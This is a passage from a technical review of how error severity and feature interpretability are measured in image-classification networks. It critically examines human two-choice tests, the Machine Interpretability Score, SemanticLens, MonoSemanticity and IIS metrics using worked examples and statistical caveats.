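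Peychev and colleagues count an error as severe only if they can't explain it another way. If a network predicts skis because the photo shows a ski mask and mountains, they classify the error as a spurious correlation and therefore as less severe. A safety engineer would probably disagree, since a pedestrian missed because of a spurious correlation is in as much danger as one missed for any other reason.

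Training can make the average mistake milder, but often makes mistakes more frequent. Bertinetto and colleagues changed the training loss of a ResNet-18 to penalise distant confusions more. On a 608-class subset of ImageNet, the average height of a mistake fell from 6.97 to 6.58, on a tree of height 13, while the error rate rose from 31.6% to 37.2%. If correct answers count as zero, the average over all images worsened from 2.20 to 2.45. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found more generally that such methods often lower average severity by adding many mild mistakes, while making about as many severe ones as before.

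The trade-off isn't inevitable. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compared a hierarchical and an ordinary classifier for microscopic algae. Each got the species wrong in 67 of 219 test images, but the hierarchical model chose a species from the right genus in 62 of those cases and the ordinary one in 45. The test set is small, but the two models clearly differed in the kind of mistakes they made.

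The severity of a network's mistakes may also help predict its accuracy on unfamiliar images. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 75 models, about half of them trained with text as well as images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels classified 73.3% of ImageNet photos correctly, against 57.9% for a CLIP model with a similar backbone, but CLIP's mistakes were milder. On ObjectNet, a collection of photos that differ strongly from ImageNet's, CLIP was more accurate, at 39.8% against 31.6%. Across all 75 models, accuracy on ObjectNet correlated at 0.96 with the mildness of mistakes on ImageNet and only 0.52 with ImageNet accuracy. Mildness was not the better predictor on a test set that closely resembles ImageNet, and among models trained in similar ways, ImageNet accuracy was already a good predictor.

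An average can improve while the number of dangerous errors stays the same, so *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) also compares how many mistakes each method makes at every level of the hierarchy. Two pedestrian detectors could be compared similarly by running both on the same encounters and counting separately how many pedestrians each misclassifies as cyclists, vehicles and background.

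## Testing whether people can predict what a feature responds to

Taxonomies and labelled datasets miss any feature that people would understand but nobody listed in advance. A more direct test of representational clarity is to show people some images that activate a feature and ask them to predict how it will respond to other images.

### The two-choice task

Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2021. The participant sees the nine images that activate a unit most strongly, the nine that activate it least, and two new images. One of the new images activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly. If the nine most activating images all show legs, the participant will probably pick the new image that shows a person walking. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

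In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to compare nine networks, chosen to vary in four ways. They thought larger networks might be easier to interpret, because a network with more units has less need to store several features in each unit.

| What varied | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
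| Design | CNNs of different width and depth (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201); a transformer (ViT-B/32) and a modernised CNN (ConvNeXt-B) |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 trained on about a million ImageNet photos, and CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million images with captions |
| Robustness | ResNet-50, and a version trained to withstand small changes designed to mislead it |

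For each network, the researchers drew 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. About 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

All nine networks scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not significant. ConvNeXt-B and the transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to their scores. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor architecture improves the interpretability of single units.

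They also suggest that modern models sacrifice interpretability for accuracy, but the evidence for this comes mainly from a second version of the test, which replaced the nine photos on each side with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Scores were lower for every network than in the photo version, and they declined as the networks' accuracy rose.

A score of 80% also exaggerates how well people understand a unit, because the two new images come from the extremes of its range. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. Units that people understood well in the easy test did not reliably score well in the harder ones. An engineer using a leg unit in a safety case needs to know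 how it responds to ordinary street scenes, few of which will be among the images that activate it most.

### Replacing participants with image similarity

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a formula, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). It uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and is tuned to human judgements.

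Let E₊ be the nine strongly activating example images and E₋ the nine weakly activating ones. Let q₊ and q₋ be the two new images, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between image q and the images in E. For each new image, the method calculates how much more it resembles the strong examples than the weak ones:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

A participant who went by similarity would answer correctly if Δ₊ were larger than Δ₋. A sigmoid function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and the MIS is the average over N = 20 tasks with different images:

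p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

MIS = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

The constant α determines how quickly p rises with the difference. The researchers fitted only this number to human answers, using 5% of the units that people had scored. Their value of 0.16 can't be right for the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and p can't exceed 0.66, yet the published scores reach 0.99. The researchers may have divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying, and the examples here also divide by it. All the similarities in the table are invented.

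| Unit | q₊ to E₊ | q₊ to E₋ | q₋ to E₊ | q₋ to E₋ | Δ₊ − Δ₋ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to legs | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Responds to legs and wheels | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| No common theme, but all weak images show corn | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The polysemantic unit for legs and wheels loses only a little, because a new image of a leg still resembles about half of the strong examples. The third unit scores as high as the leg unit even though its strong images have nothing in common. Rearranging the formula shows why:

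Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The first bracket measures which of the new images looks more like the strong examples, and the second measures which looks more like the weak ones. For the leg unit, the first bracket contributes 0.33 of the 0.38 score. For the third unit, it contributes 0.03, and almost all of the score comes from ruling out the picture of corn. An engineer who calculates the MIS could report the two parts separately. The clarity measure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, by contrast, concerns only the common theme of a unit's examples.

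### How well the score matches human answers

Across models, the MIS had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the human scores from 2023. This is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation uses 14 data points for nine networks, two of which the earlier study had tested in several settings. If those settings include the harder versions of the task, the harder versions probably account for much of the correlation, since the networks hardly differ on the easy one. Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced DreamSim with two older similarity measures, which gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 across models but were clearly worse at predicting the scores of single units.

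The correlation across units is better evidence. It was 0.80 with DreamSim and about 0.5 and 0.7 with the older measures. Each unit's human score is rough because it is based on only thirty answers (a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points). The researchers estimate that this noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82.

They also tested whether the MIS could predict how well people would do on units that nobody had yet tested on people. From these units, they picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The highest groups averaged 0.99 in both models, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 people then did the two-choice task, they scored highest on the units with a high MIS and lowest on those with a low MIS, with randomly chosen units in between. The MIS is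 therefore a good substitute for the two-choice task, but it shares any faults that the task has.

### Results for 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 models, nearly all from timm, a public library of vision networks. Every model had at least some training on ImageNet. The calculation took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor, while human tests on this scale would have cost over a billion dollars. The average MIS per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91.

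GoogLeNet came first, and the other networks from the 2023 study followed in this order: CLIP ResNet-50, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, the robust ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-B and CLIP ViT-B/32. The older CNNs thus scored higher than the transformers, but they also scored higher than ConvNeXt-B, which is a CNN too. The CLIP version ranked above the ordinary one for ResNet-50 and below it for ViT-B/32, so the effect of training data seems to depend on the architecture. The order also differs from Network Dissection's, where GoogLeNet came fourth of five. The MIS averages over units instead of counting different concepts, so a narrow network with a few clear concepts can score well.

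Most of the differences between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but the models with the widest spread had a second cluster of units just above 0.5, which people could hardly interpret. An engineer might accept such a model if the safety case relies on a few clear units, but would have to check that important decisions don't depend on the unclear ones.

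Across the 835 models, the average MIS fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. The paper's scatter plot gives a Pearson correlation of −0.54 and a rank correlation of −0.59, while its text gives −0.50 and −0.55. A straight line through the data therefore accounts for only 25–29% of the variation in MIS between models. Many models of similar accuracy differ in MIS, so an engineer can look for one that does well on both.

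This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because the list includes at least a dozen versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their weights, and many other near-duplicates. More accurate models also tend to be newer and to have different layers and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself reduces clarity. Input resolution, at least, seemed to have no influence.

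### Layer width and training time

Wider layers had clearer units, as expected if superposition makes units hard to read. The correlation between a layer's relative width within its network and its average MIS was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.41 for batch normalisation layers. Each correlation comes from only five averaged points, which hides the variation between layers, and wider layers also tend to lie deeper in the network. Depth had its own effect, with the MIS high at the start of a network, dropping over the first fifth, rising steadily and dropping again in the last tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues take the results as a hint that developers should widen layers rather than add more of them, which fits what Bau and colleagues found when they widened AlexNet.

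To see how the clarity of features changes during training, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured the MIS after each one. It rose sharply to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which are useful because blue in an image makes a fish more likely, and later replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to recognise.

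The features of the first epoch are too simple for accurate recognition, so the decline isn't a reason to stop training early. The measure also has a limit, since the units scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of them depended on colour. People can easily predict what a unit that responds to blue will respond to, but they learn little from it about whether a detector recognises legs.

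### A shortcut in the two-choice task

The problem in the corn example can also affect human tests. Colin and colleagues checked how often people can answer correctly without knowing what activates the unit. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. If people relied only on what the unit responds to, they should have scored 50%.

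For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Participants could evidently rule out one of the two images by comparing it with the weak examples, and could do so more often for ResNet-50.

This matters because the original difference between the two networks was small. With useful examples, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues rank the transformer higher.

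The reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives (83 − 60.0)/(100 − 60.0) = 0.58 for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 0.57 for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie. It is safer to conclude that the two-choice task can't rank these networks. The MIS has the same weakness, because ruling out the wrong image also raises the score. The two networks' baselines differ by about 6 points, while the average MIS varies by only 11 points across all 835 models.

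### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tests that have no wrong image to rule out. In both, the participant sees a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photos that activate it strongly, and heatmaps that mark where it is active in each photo.

The localizability test then shows a new photo and asks the participant to click where she expects the feature to be active. A heatmap of the new photo provides the answer. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the one she clicked, and let m be the share with a value below the average. The score is

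0.5 · p/m if p is less than m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

Suppose the feature responds to legs, and 80% of the pixels in a street photo are below the average. A click on a leg, at a pixel hotter than 95% of the others, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875. A click on the pavement, at a pixel hotter than 40% of the others, scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a spot of average activation. Someone who clicks at random scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, where m is the share of pixels with below-average activation. That is 0.35 for the leg feature and 0.5 for a diffuse feature with half its pixels below the average. The scale is therefore stricter for features that are active in a small area. People may still be able to score well without understanding the feature by always clicking on the main object, because the researchers selected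 features that matter for recognising it.

In the semanticity test, participants describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers use CLIP to measure how plausible a description is by comparing it with image crops around the points where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong features score about 0.19 on average. The researchers also use a language model to measure agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. For example, three people who write "legs", "people walking" and "trousers" agree more than they would if one of them wrote "pavement".

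### How the researchers chose the features

Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of features in each network and tested the features it learned rather than single units. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's output. For one photo from each of 559 broad classes, they picked the three features that mattered most to the classifier's prediction, which gave 1,677 trials per network. Some features were picked for several photos, so the number of different features ranged from 545 to 1,305 per network.

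Spreading the trials over many features made the averages more reliable. In a pilot study on 80 units, testing 30 of them in full gave a steadier estimate than testing all 80 with a single image three times each. The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks. Paying each person $2.95 cost about $1,300 for six networks, so a company could afford to test its own shortlist this way.

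### Scores for six transformers

The researchers tested six models. Two are vision transformers trained with class labels, the small ViT-S and the base-size ViT-B. The other four are base-size foundation models, which are general-purpose backbones trained on very large image collections. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The table gives median localizability (multiplied by 100), median plausibility, median agreement and average confidence.

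| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement, with a lead of 6 to 15 points on localizability. ViT-S also beat them on all three, but DINOv3 and CLIP came within a point of it on localizability.

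People felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which came last in localizability and agreement, so their confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. An engineer who finds a model's features obvious could be wrong about what they mean, so it is worth testing such impressions on new images.

Several checks support the ranking. It stayed broadly the same when Colin and colleagues made the heatmaps with a different method. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder for each network and kept only the features that appeared in both autoencoders, between 50% and 84% of the total. This changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both label-trained networks stayed ahead. Plausibility was assessed using CLIP, one of the tested networks, which might have favoured it, but six alternatives gave similar results.

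A more serious worry is that the autoencoders captured some networks' activations better than others. They captured about 71% of the variation for ViT-S and ViT-B, 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. The researchers argue that these differences can't explain the results, because ViT-S and ViT-B have the same figure but differ by 5.7 points in localizability. But across all six networks, the rank correlation between reconstruction quality and localizability is −0.77. The label-trained networks might lead partly because their autoencoders left out the features that were hardest to interpret.

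The choice of images may also have helped the networks trained to predict ImageNet labels, since the autoencoders, the classifier and the test photos all used ImageNet. A company that builds pedestrian detectors should repeat the test on street images before it rejects a foundation model. The study also provides no new evidence about CNNs, because the full test covered only transformers.

### What predicted clear features

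Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between clarity and performance on two other tasks, as with ImageNet accuracy. Segmentation performance had correlations of −0.54 with localizability, −0.77 with plausibility and −0.69 with agreement. Performance at identifying which image patches belong to the same object had correlations close to zero with all of these measures.

Locality, or how concentrated a feature's activation is, was the best predictor. The researchers measured it on each heatmap x with n pixels:

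H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the (non-negative) pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, H is 0 if all have the same value, 0.59 if two are equal and the others are zero, and 1 if only one is active. A network's average H correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The explanation seems to be that people can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it is active only on a pedestrian's shoe than when it covers half the street.

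Some of this correlation may come from the way the tests work. Plausibility compares a description with small crops around the points of highest activation, and a crop can contain all of a concentrated feature but only part of a diffuse one. Agreement uses only people's words, so it avoids this problem, and its correlation with locality was the weakest of the three (p = 0.048). In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that neither concentrated nor rare activation reliably predicted a single unit's score in the two-choice task.

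Clarity also increased with coarse semantic alignment, which is how closely a network's similarities between broad categories match people's, such as whether a buffalo is closer to a spider than to grass. The correlations with the three measures were 0.84 to 0.85 on one dataset of human judgements, but 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant on a second. Neither agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, nor attention to the same parts of an image as people predicted clarity.

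Because these positive findings rest on only six networks, they are almost as fragile as the negative ones. Colin and colleagues report 27 correlations between clarity and possible predictors, so one or two would be significant by chance. Only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The researchers also acknowledge that locality and coarse alignment may be correlated, in which case six networks are too few to tell which one matters.

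Developers may be able to make features more localizable through training. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher in localizability than DINOv2 and was one of the most capable networks in the study. The two networks also differ in other ways, so a proper test would train the same network with and without the part of the objective that promotes locality.

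### Why the two studies disagree about accuracy

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that clarity falls as accuracy rises, while Colin and colleagues describe the two as unrelated, but their data hardly conflict. Colin and colleagues' correlations with ImageNet accuracy range from −0.48 to −0.60, about the same as the −0.54 across 835 models. With six networks, a correlation of −0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.93 to 0.54. If the true correlation were −0.54, a study of six networks would find a significant result only about one time in five. It would need about 25 networks to find one four times in five.

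The studies measured different things, so the true relationships could still differ. The MIS results are for single units. If more accurate networks pack more features into each unit, their units become harder to interpret even if every feature stays as clear. A sparse autoencoder that separated the features would then remove some or all of the trade-off. Zimmermann and colleagues found mixed evidence for this when they calculated the MIS for autoencoder features. In one layer of ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 for the units to as much as 0.922 for the features. In a layer of GoogLeNet that already scored 0.912, the features were no clearer than the units.

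The studies also looked at different layers. The MIS averages cover every layer except the first and last, while Colin and colleagues tested only the final features. Higher accuracy could be associated with less interpretable middle layers and have no effect on the final ones.

The studies also tested different kinds of models. The 835 models include many CNNs and range in accuracy from about 60% to 90%. All six networks in the later study were transformers, five had the same size, and DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP were about equally accurate, so any effect of accuracy is harder to see. Ruling out the wrong image can also raise the MIS, so some of its decline with accuracy could mean only that this shortcut works less well in newer models. Calculating the first bracket of the formula separately for all 835 models would test that.

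If a safety case relies on single units, the MIS results give engineers a reason to expect somewhat less readable units from a more accurate backbone, and to measure them before choosing it. If it relies on autoencoder features from the last layer, the training method deserves at least as much attention as accuracy, since CLIP and SigLIP were about equally accurate but differed by 8 points in localizability.

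## Scoring features with a separate foundation model

A unit can get a high MIS even if the images that activate it have nothing in common, because people could still rule out the wrong answer. Some newer scores use only the activating images and measure whether they share a theme, using a second network to rate how similar they are. This network is usually a foundation model such as CLIP or DINOv2. The scores therefore depend on what the second network can distinguish, which matters to engineers who work with scans or infrared footage.

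### How SemanticLens works

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), starts with three steps for each unit.

1. Run a large set of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images were enough for a stable average embedding.
2. Crop each image to the region that matters for the activation. For CNNs, a heatmap method called concept relevance propagation finds this region, and the crop covers everything above 1% of the heatmap's highest value.
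3. Run the crops through the foundation model, which turns each one into a vector called an embedding. Crops with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions.

Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the unit's n embeddings v₁ to vₙ:

clarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / (n(n − 1))

A faster version scales each embedding to length 1, takes their average v̄, and gives the same result without comparing pairs:

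clarity = (‖v̄‖² − 1/n) · n/(n − 1)

Suppose a unit's three crops show a pedestrian's leg, a cyclist's leg and a bicycle wheel, with the invented embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The two legs have a similarity of 0.8, the cyclist's leg and the wheel 0.6, and the pedestrian's leg and the wheel 0. The clarity is 1.4/3 = 0.47. (The CBM Clarity metric, despite its name, is a different measure.)

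To measure polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm divides the crops into groups, and SemanticLens adds up the embeddings in each group. Polysemanticity is 1 minus the clarity of these sums. The experiments always used two groups, so with sums u₁ and u₂ the formula becomes

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(u₁, u₂)

In the example, the legs form one group, with the sum (1.8, 0.6), and the wheel forms the other. The cosine between the two groups is 0.32, so the polysemanticity is 0.68.

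Redundancy describes a whole layer. Each of its m units gets the average embedding θ of its crops, and SemanticLens looks up the most similar other unit:

redundancy = (1/m) Σₖ maxⱼ≠ₖ cos(θₖ, θⱼ)

If the three vectors above were the averages of three units, their best matches would be 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the redundancy would be 0.73. Units with similar meanings may still serve different purposes. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish, which a network may need to distinguish.

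All three measures leave out weaker activations, so they can miss a unit's rarer concepts. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a unit in the language model GPT-2 small that had almost 50 times as many examples of one behaviour as of another. Thirty examples from such a unit would on average include less than one of the rarer behaviour, so the unit would look clear.

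### Agreement with people

Dreyer and colleagues recruited over 218 people online to check the measures. In the clarity study, participants compared two sets of crops, chose the one with the more obvious theme, and rated how easy a set was to understand. In the polysemanticity study, they counted the themes in a set. The correlations between the computed measures and people's answers were above 0.74. In a third study, participants saw three sets of crops, two from the same unit and one from another, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, compared with over 97% for the foundation models' embeddings.

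These results don't fully support using the scores to compare architectures, because every unit in the studies came from the last feature layer of a ResNet. The correlations for the third study may also be somewhat too high. The researchers kept only 59 of its 108 sets of answers, partly because they excluded participants whose confidence did not fall as the image sets became more similar. Participants also saw only images that strongly activate the unit, as in many earlier checks.

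### Why ResNets scored higher than vision transformers

Dreyer and colleagues then scored the last feature layer of several common ImageNet networks. The ResNets had clearer units than the vision transformers. ResNet-101 had high redundancy, which they attribute to its many units per layer. The narrower ResNet-18 had high polysemanticity, perhaps because it has too few units for each concept to have its own. Part of ResNet-101's high redundancy may come from how the score is calculated, because the redundancy score uses each unit's best match, and a layer with 2,048 units offers more chances of a close match than one with 512.

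Among the CNNs, clarity tended to rise with accuracy. ResNet50v2, which has the same architecture as ResNet-50 but was trained longer and better, was clearer and more accurate. But the average MIS fell as accuracy rose, perhaps because it covers nearly all layers and not just the last.

The researchers attribute the gap between ResNets and transformers to the activation function. ResNets use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so a high value can signal one specific pattern. Vision transformers often use smoother functions without this cut-off, which allows several concepts to overlap in the same unit. The MIS ranking of nine well-known networks fits this explanation: the two transformers and ConvNeXt-B, which all use smoother functions, came last. But these three are also newer and differ from the others in many ways, so a proper test would train the same architecture once with ReLU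 and once with a smoother function.

The method may also put transformers at a disadvantage. Concept relevance propagation did not yet work for them, so Dreyer and colleagues used enlarged activation maps instead to crop images to the relevant regions. If these crops contain more background, the transformers' clarity scores fall even if their features are just as clear. An engineer can check this by using activation maps to crop the images for both architectures.

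### Training for clearer units

In a separate experiment, Dreyer and colleagues trained four CNNs on a small subset of ImageNet with different settings. One setting added a sparsity penalty on the activations Z of the last feature layer:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ|Zᵢ| / k⁺

Here k⁺ is the number of units that are not zero. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 80, in percent.

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
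|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Clarity rose by 9 to 15 points in every network. Dropout, which switched off 40% of units at random during training, had a smaller effect. It raised clarity from 41.8% to 47.1% in VGG-13 and from 35.5% to 39.6% in the version with batch normalisation, but changed clarity in the ResNets by at most one point. It also made the VGG units more redundant, as one would expect if other units must compensate for those switched off.

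The tables don't list accuracy, so they don't show whether either method makes the network worse at its task. An engineer who wants to use the sparsity penalty would have to train the backbone with several values of λ and measure both accuracy and interpretability.

Batch normalisation lowered VGG-13's clarity by about six points, consistent with the loss of detectors that Bau and colleagues saw in AlexNet. The task had an even larger effect on some networks. ResNet-50's clarity was 44.3% when it had to name individual classes, but 29.8% when it only had to distinguish animals from objects. A detector trained on the single class "pedestrian" might therefore develop clearer features if its labels also distinguished cyclists, children and wheelchair users, though nobody seems to have tested this.

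The polysemanticity scores are harder to interpret. A typical ResNet-34 unit scores 91.5%, which means that its two groups of crops have almost unrelated average embeddings. If the groups were equally large, the crops within each would need an average similarity above 0.8 to give a clarity of 45%. Nearly every unit would then respond to exactly two very clear concepts, which seems unlikely. The clustering may often separate a few odd crops from the rest instead, in which case the score mainly detects outliers.

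### Monosemanticity scores for autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features can be scored in the same way, and Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a widely used measure for this. Their MonoSemanticity score uses all images instead of only the top ones and weights each pair by how strongly both images activate the feature. Let aₙ be the activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and eₙ the image's embedding from DINOv2:

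MS = Σ aₙaₘ cos(eₙ, eₘ) / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. The researchers can't have used that formula, because it would give a feature active on 1% of images a score of at most about 0.0001, and their scores reach 1.00.

They applied the measure to five layers of a large CLIP transformer. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored at least 0.57 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

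Much of this contrast may come from sparsity alone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photos show legs, the leg photos have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A feature with an activation of 1 on the leg photos and 0 elsewhere scores 0.9. A unit with an activation of 1 on the leg photos, 0 on one other photo and 0.5 on the remaining 989 scores 0.0003, although the same ten photos activate it most. SemanticLens would give both a clarity of 0.9 if it used those ten. The low score is partly justified, since the second unit is at least half active on nearly every photo, but it doesn't mean that the unit's strongest responses lack a theme. For the same reason, the ordinary units of a ReLU network would tend to score higher than those of a transformer.

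A dictionary's best score is also a poor guide to the scores of its other features. Across all features, scores improved as the dictionary widened to four times the width of the layer, then fell below those of the smallest dictionary. Stricter sparsity gave clearer features but lost more of the original information. With at most one active feature per image on average, the autoencoder captured 31.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 66.8% for 20 features and 74.9% for 50. A safety case based on the clearest dictionary could therefore leave out most of what the layer represents.

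Pach and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing. People chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time overall, 93.5% when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, and 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1. A small difference between two features' scores is therefore almost no evidence that one is more focused, though an average over thousands of features can still be reliable.

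Later papers use such scores to evaluate new training methods. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports clearer features from a ResNet-18 when the autoencoder's training gave more weight to reconstructing units that were already clear. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties to autoencoders that already limit the number of active features, and measures interpretability mainly with the MonoSemanticity score. Since that score can rise just because weak activations disappear, a test with people or SemanticLens clarity would be a useful second check.

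### The Inherent Interpretability Score

A foundation model can also supply the concepts. *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS), which measures how much of a backbone's accuracy remains when a classifier can use only a few concepts per image.

The method first assembles a library of concepts, which can be image patches, groups of patches or phrases that a language model suggests for each class. Each concept gets a vector in the backbone's feature space. For phrases, CLIP rates how well the phrase fits each image, and training finds the vector whose dot products with the image features best match the ratings. The method then describes every image by its dot products with all the concept vectors, sets a share s of the weakest to zero, and trains a linear classifier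 on what remains. With 200 concepts and s = 0.9, the classifier sees about 20 concepts per image. The score averages the retained accuracy over all levels of sparsity:

R(s) = accuracy with concepts / accuracy with the original features

IIS = ∫₀¹ R(s) ds

Shen and colleagues tested five ResNets, two vision transformers, four ConvNeXts and three Swin transformers. IIS rose with accuracy on ImageNet and three smaller datasets, most clearly between small and large versions of the same architecture. The pattern was less consistent across architectures. At one level of sparsity, for example, ViT-B kept 97.4% of its original 80.58% accuracy, while Swin-T kept 96.6% of its slightly higher 81.46%.

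Both axes of this comparison involve accuracy, so part of the correlation could come from how the score is defined. Dividing by the original accuracy removes the most direct link, because a backbone that keeps 97% of its accuracy gets the same ratio whether it started at 60% or 90%. But the ratio is misleading for poor networks, since one that guesses at random is equally bad with and without concepts and so gets a perfect score. Shen and colleagues saw high scores at the start of training for this reason, but argue that this doesn't affect the use of IIS on fully trained networks.

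Even among good networks, accuracy can still affect the score less directly. A more accurate backbone usually separates the classes more cleanly, so it may stay accurate when its features are compressed into almost any set of directions, including meaningless ones. The ImageNet phrase library has 4,751 concepts, more than twice the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Before any concept values are set to zero, they will normally contain enough information to reconstruct all the features, so the classifier could match the original accuracy even if every phrase were wrong. Repeating the calculation with random directions would show how much of the score depends on the concepts. If the score from random directions rose just as fast with accuracy, the correlation would not be evidence that better backbones are easier to understand.

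The paper also claims that training for interpretability improves accuracy. Fine-tuning with a simplified IIS raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.66% to 77.36% and that of three newer backbones by 0.2 to 0.5 points. However, in a comparison of settings, apparently also on ResNet-50, accuracy was 76.62% with no sparsity, 77.07% with s = 0.1 and 76.67% with s = 0.9. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on using fewer concepts, and some of it may come from further training.

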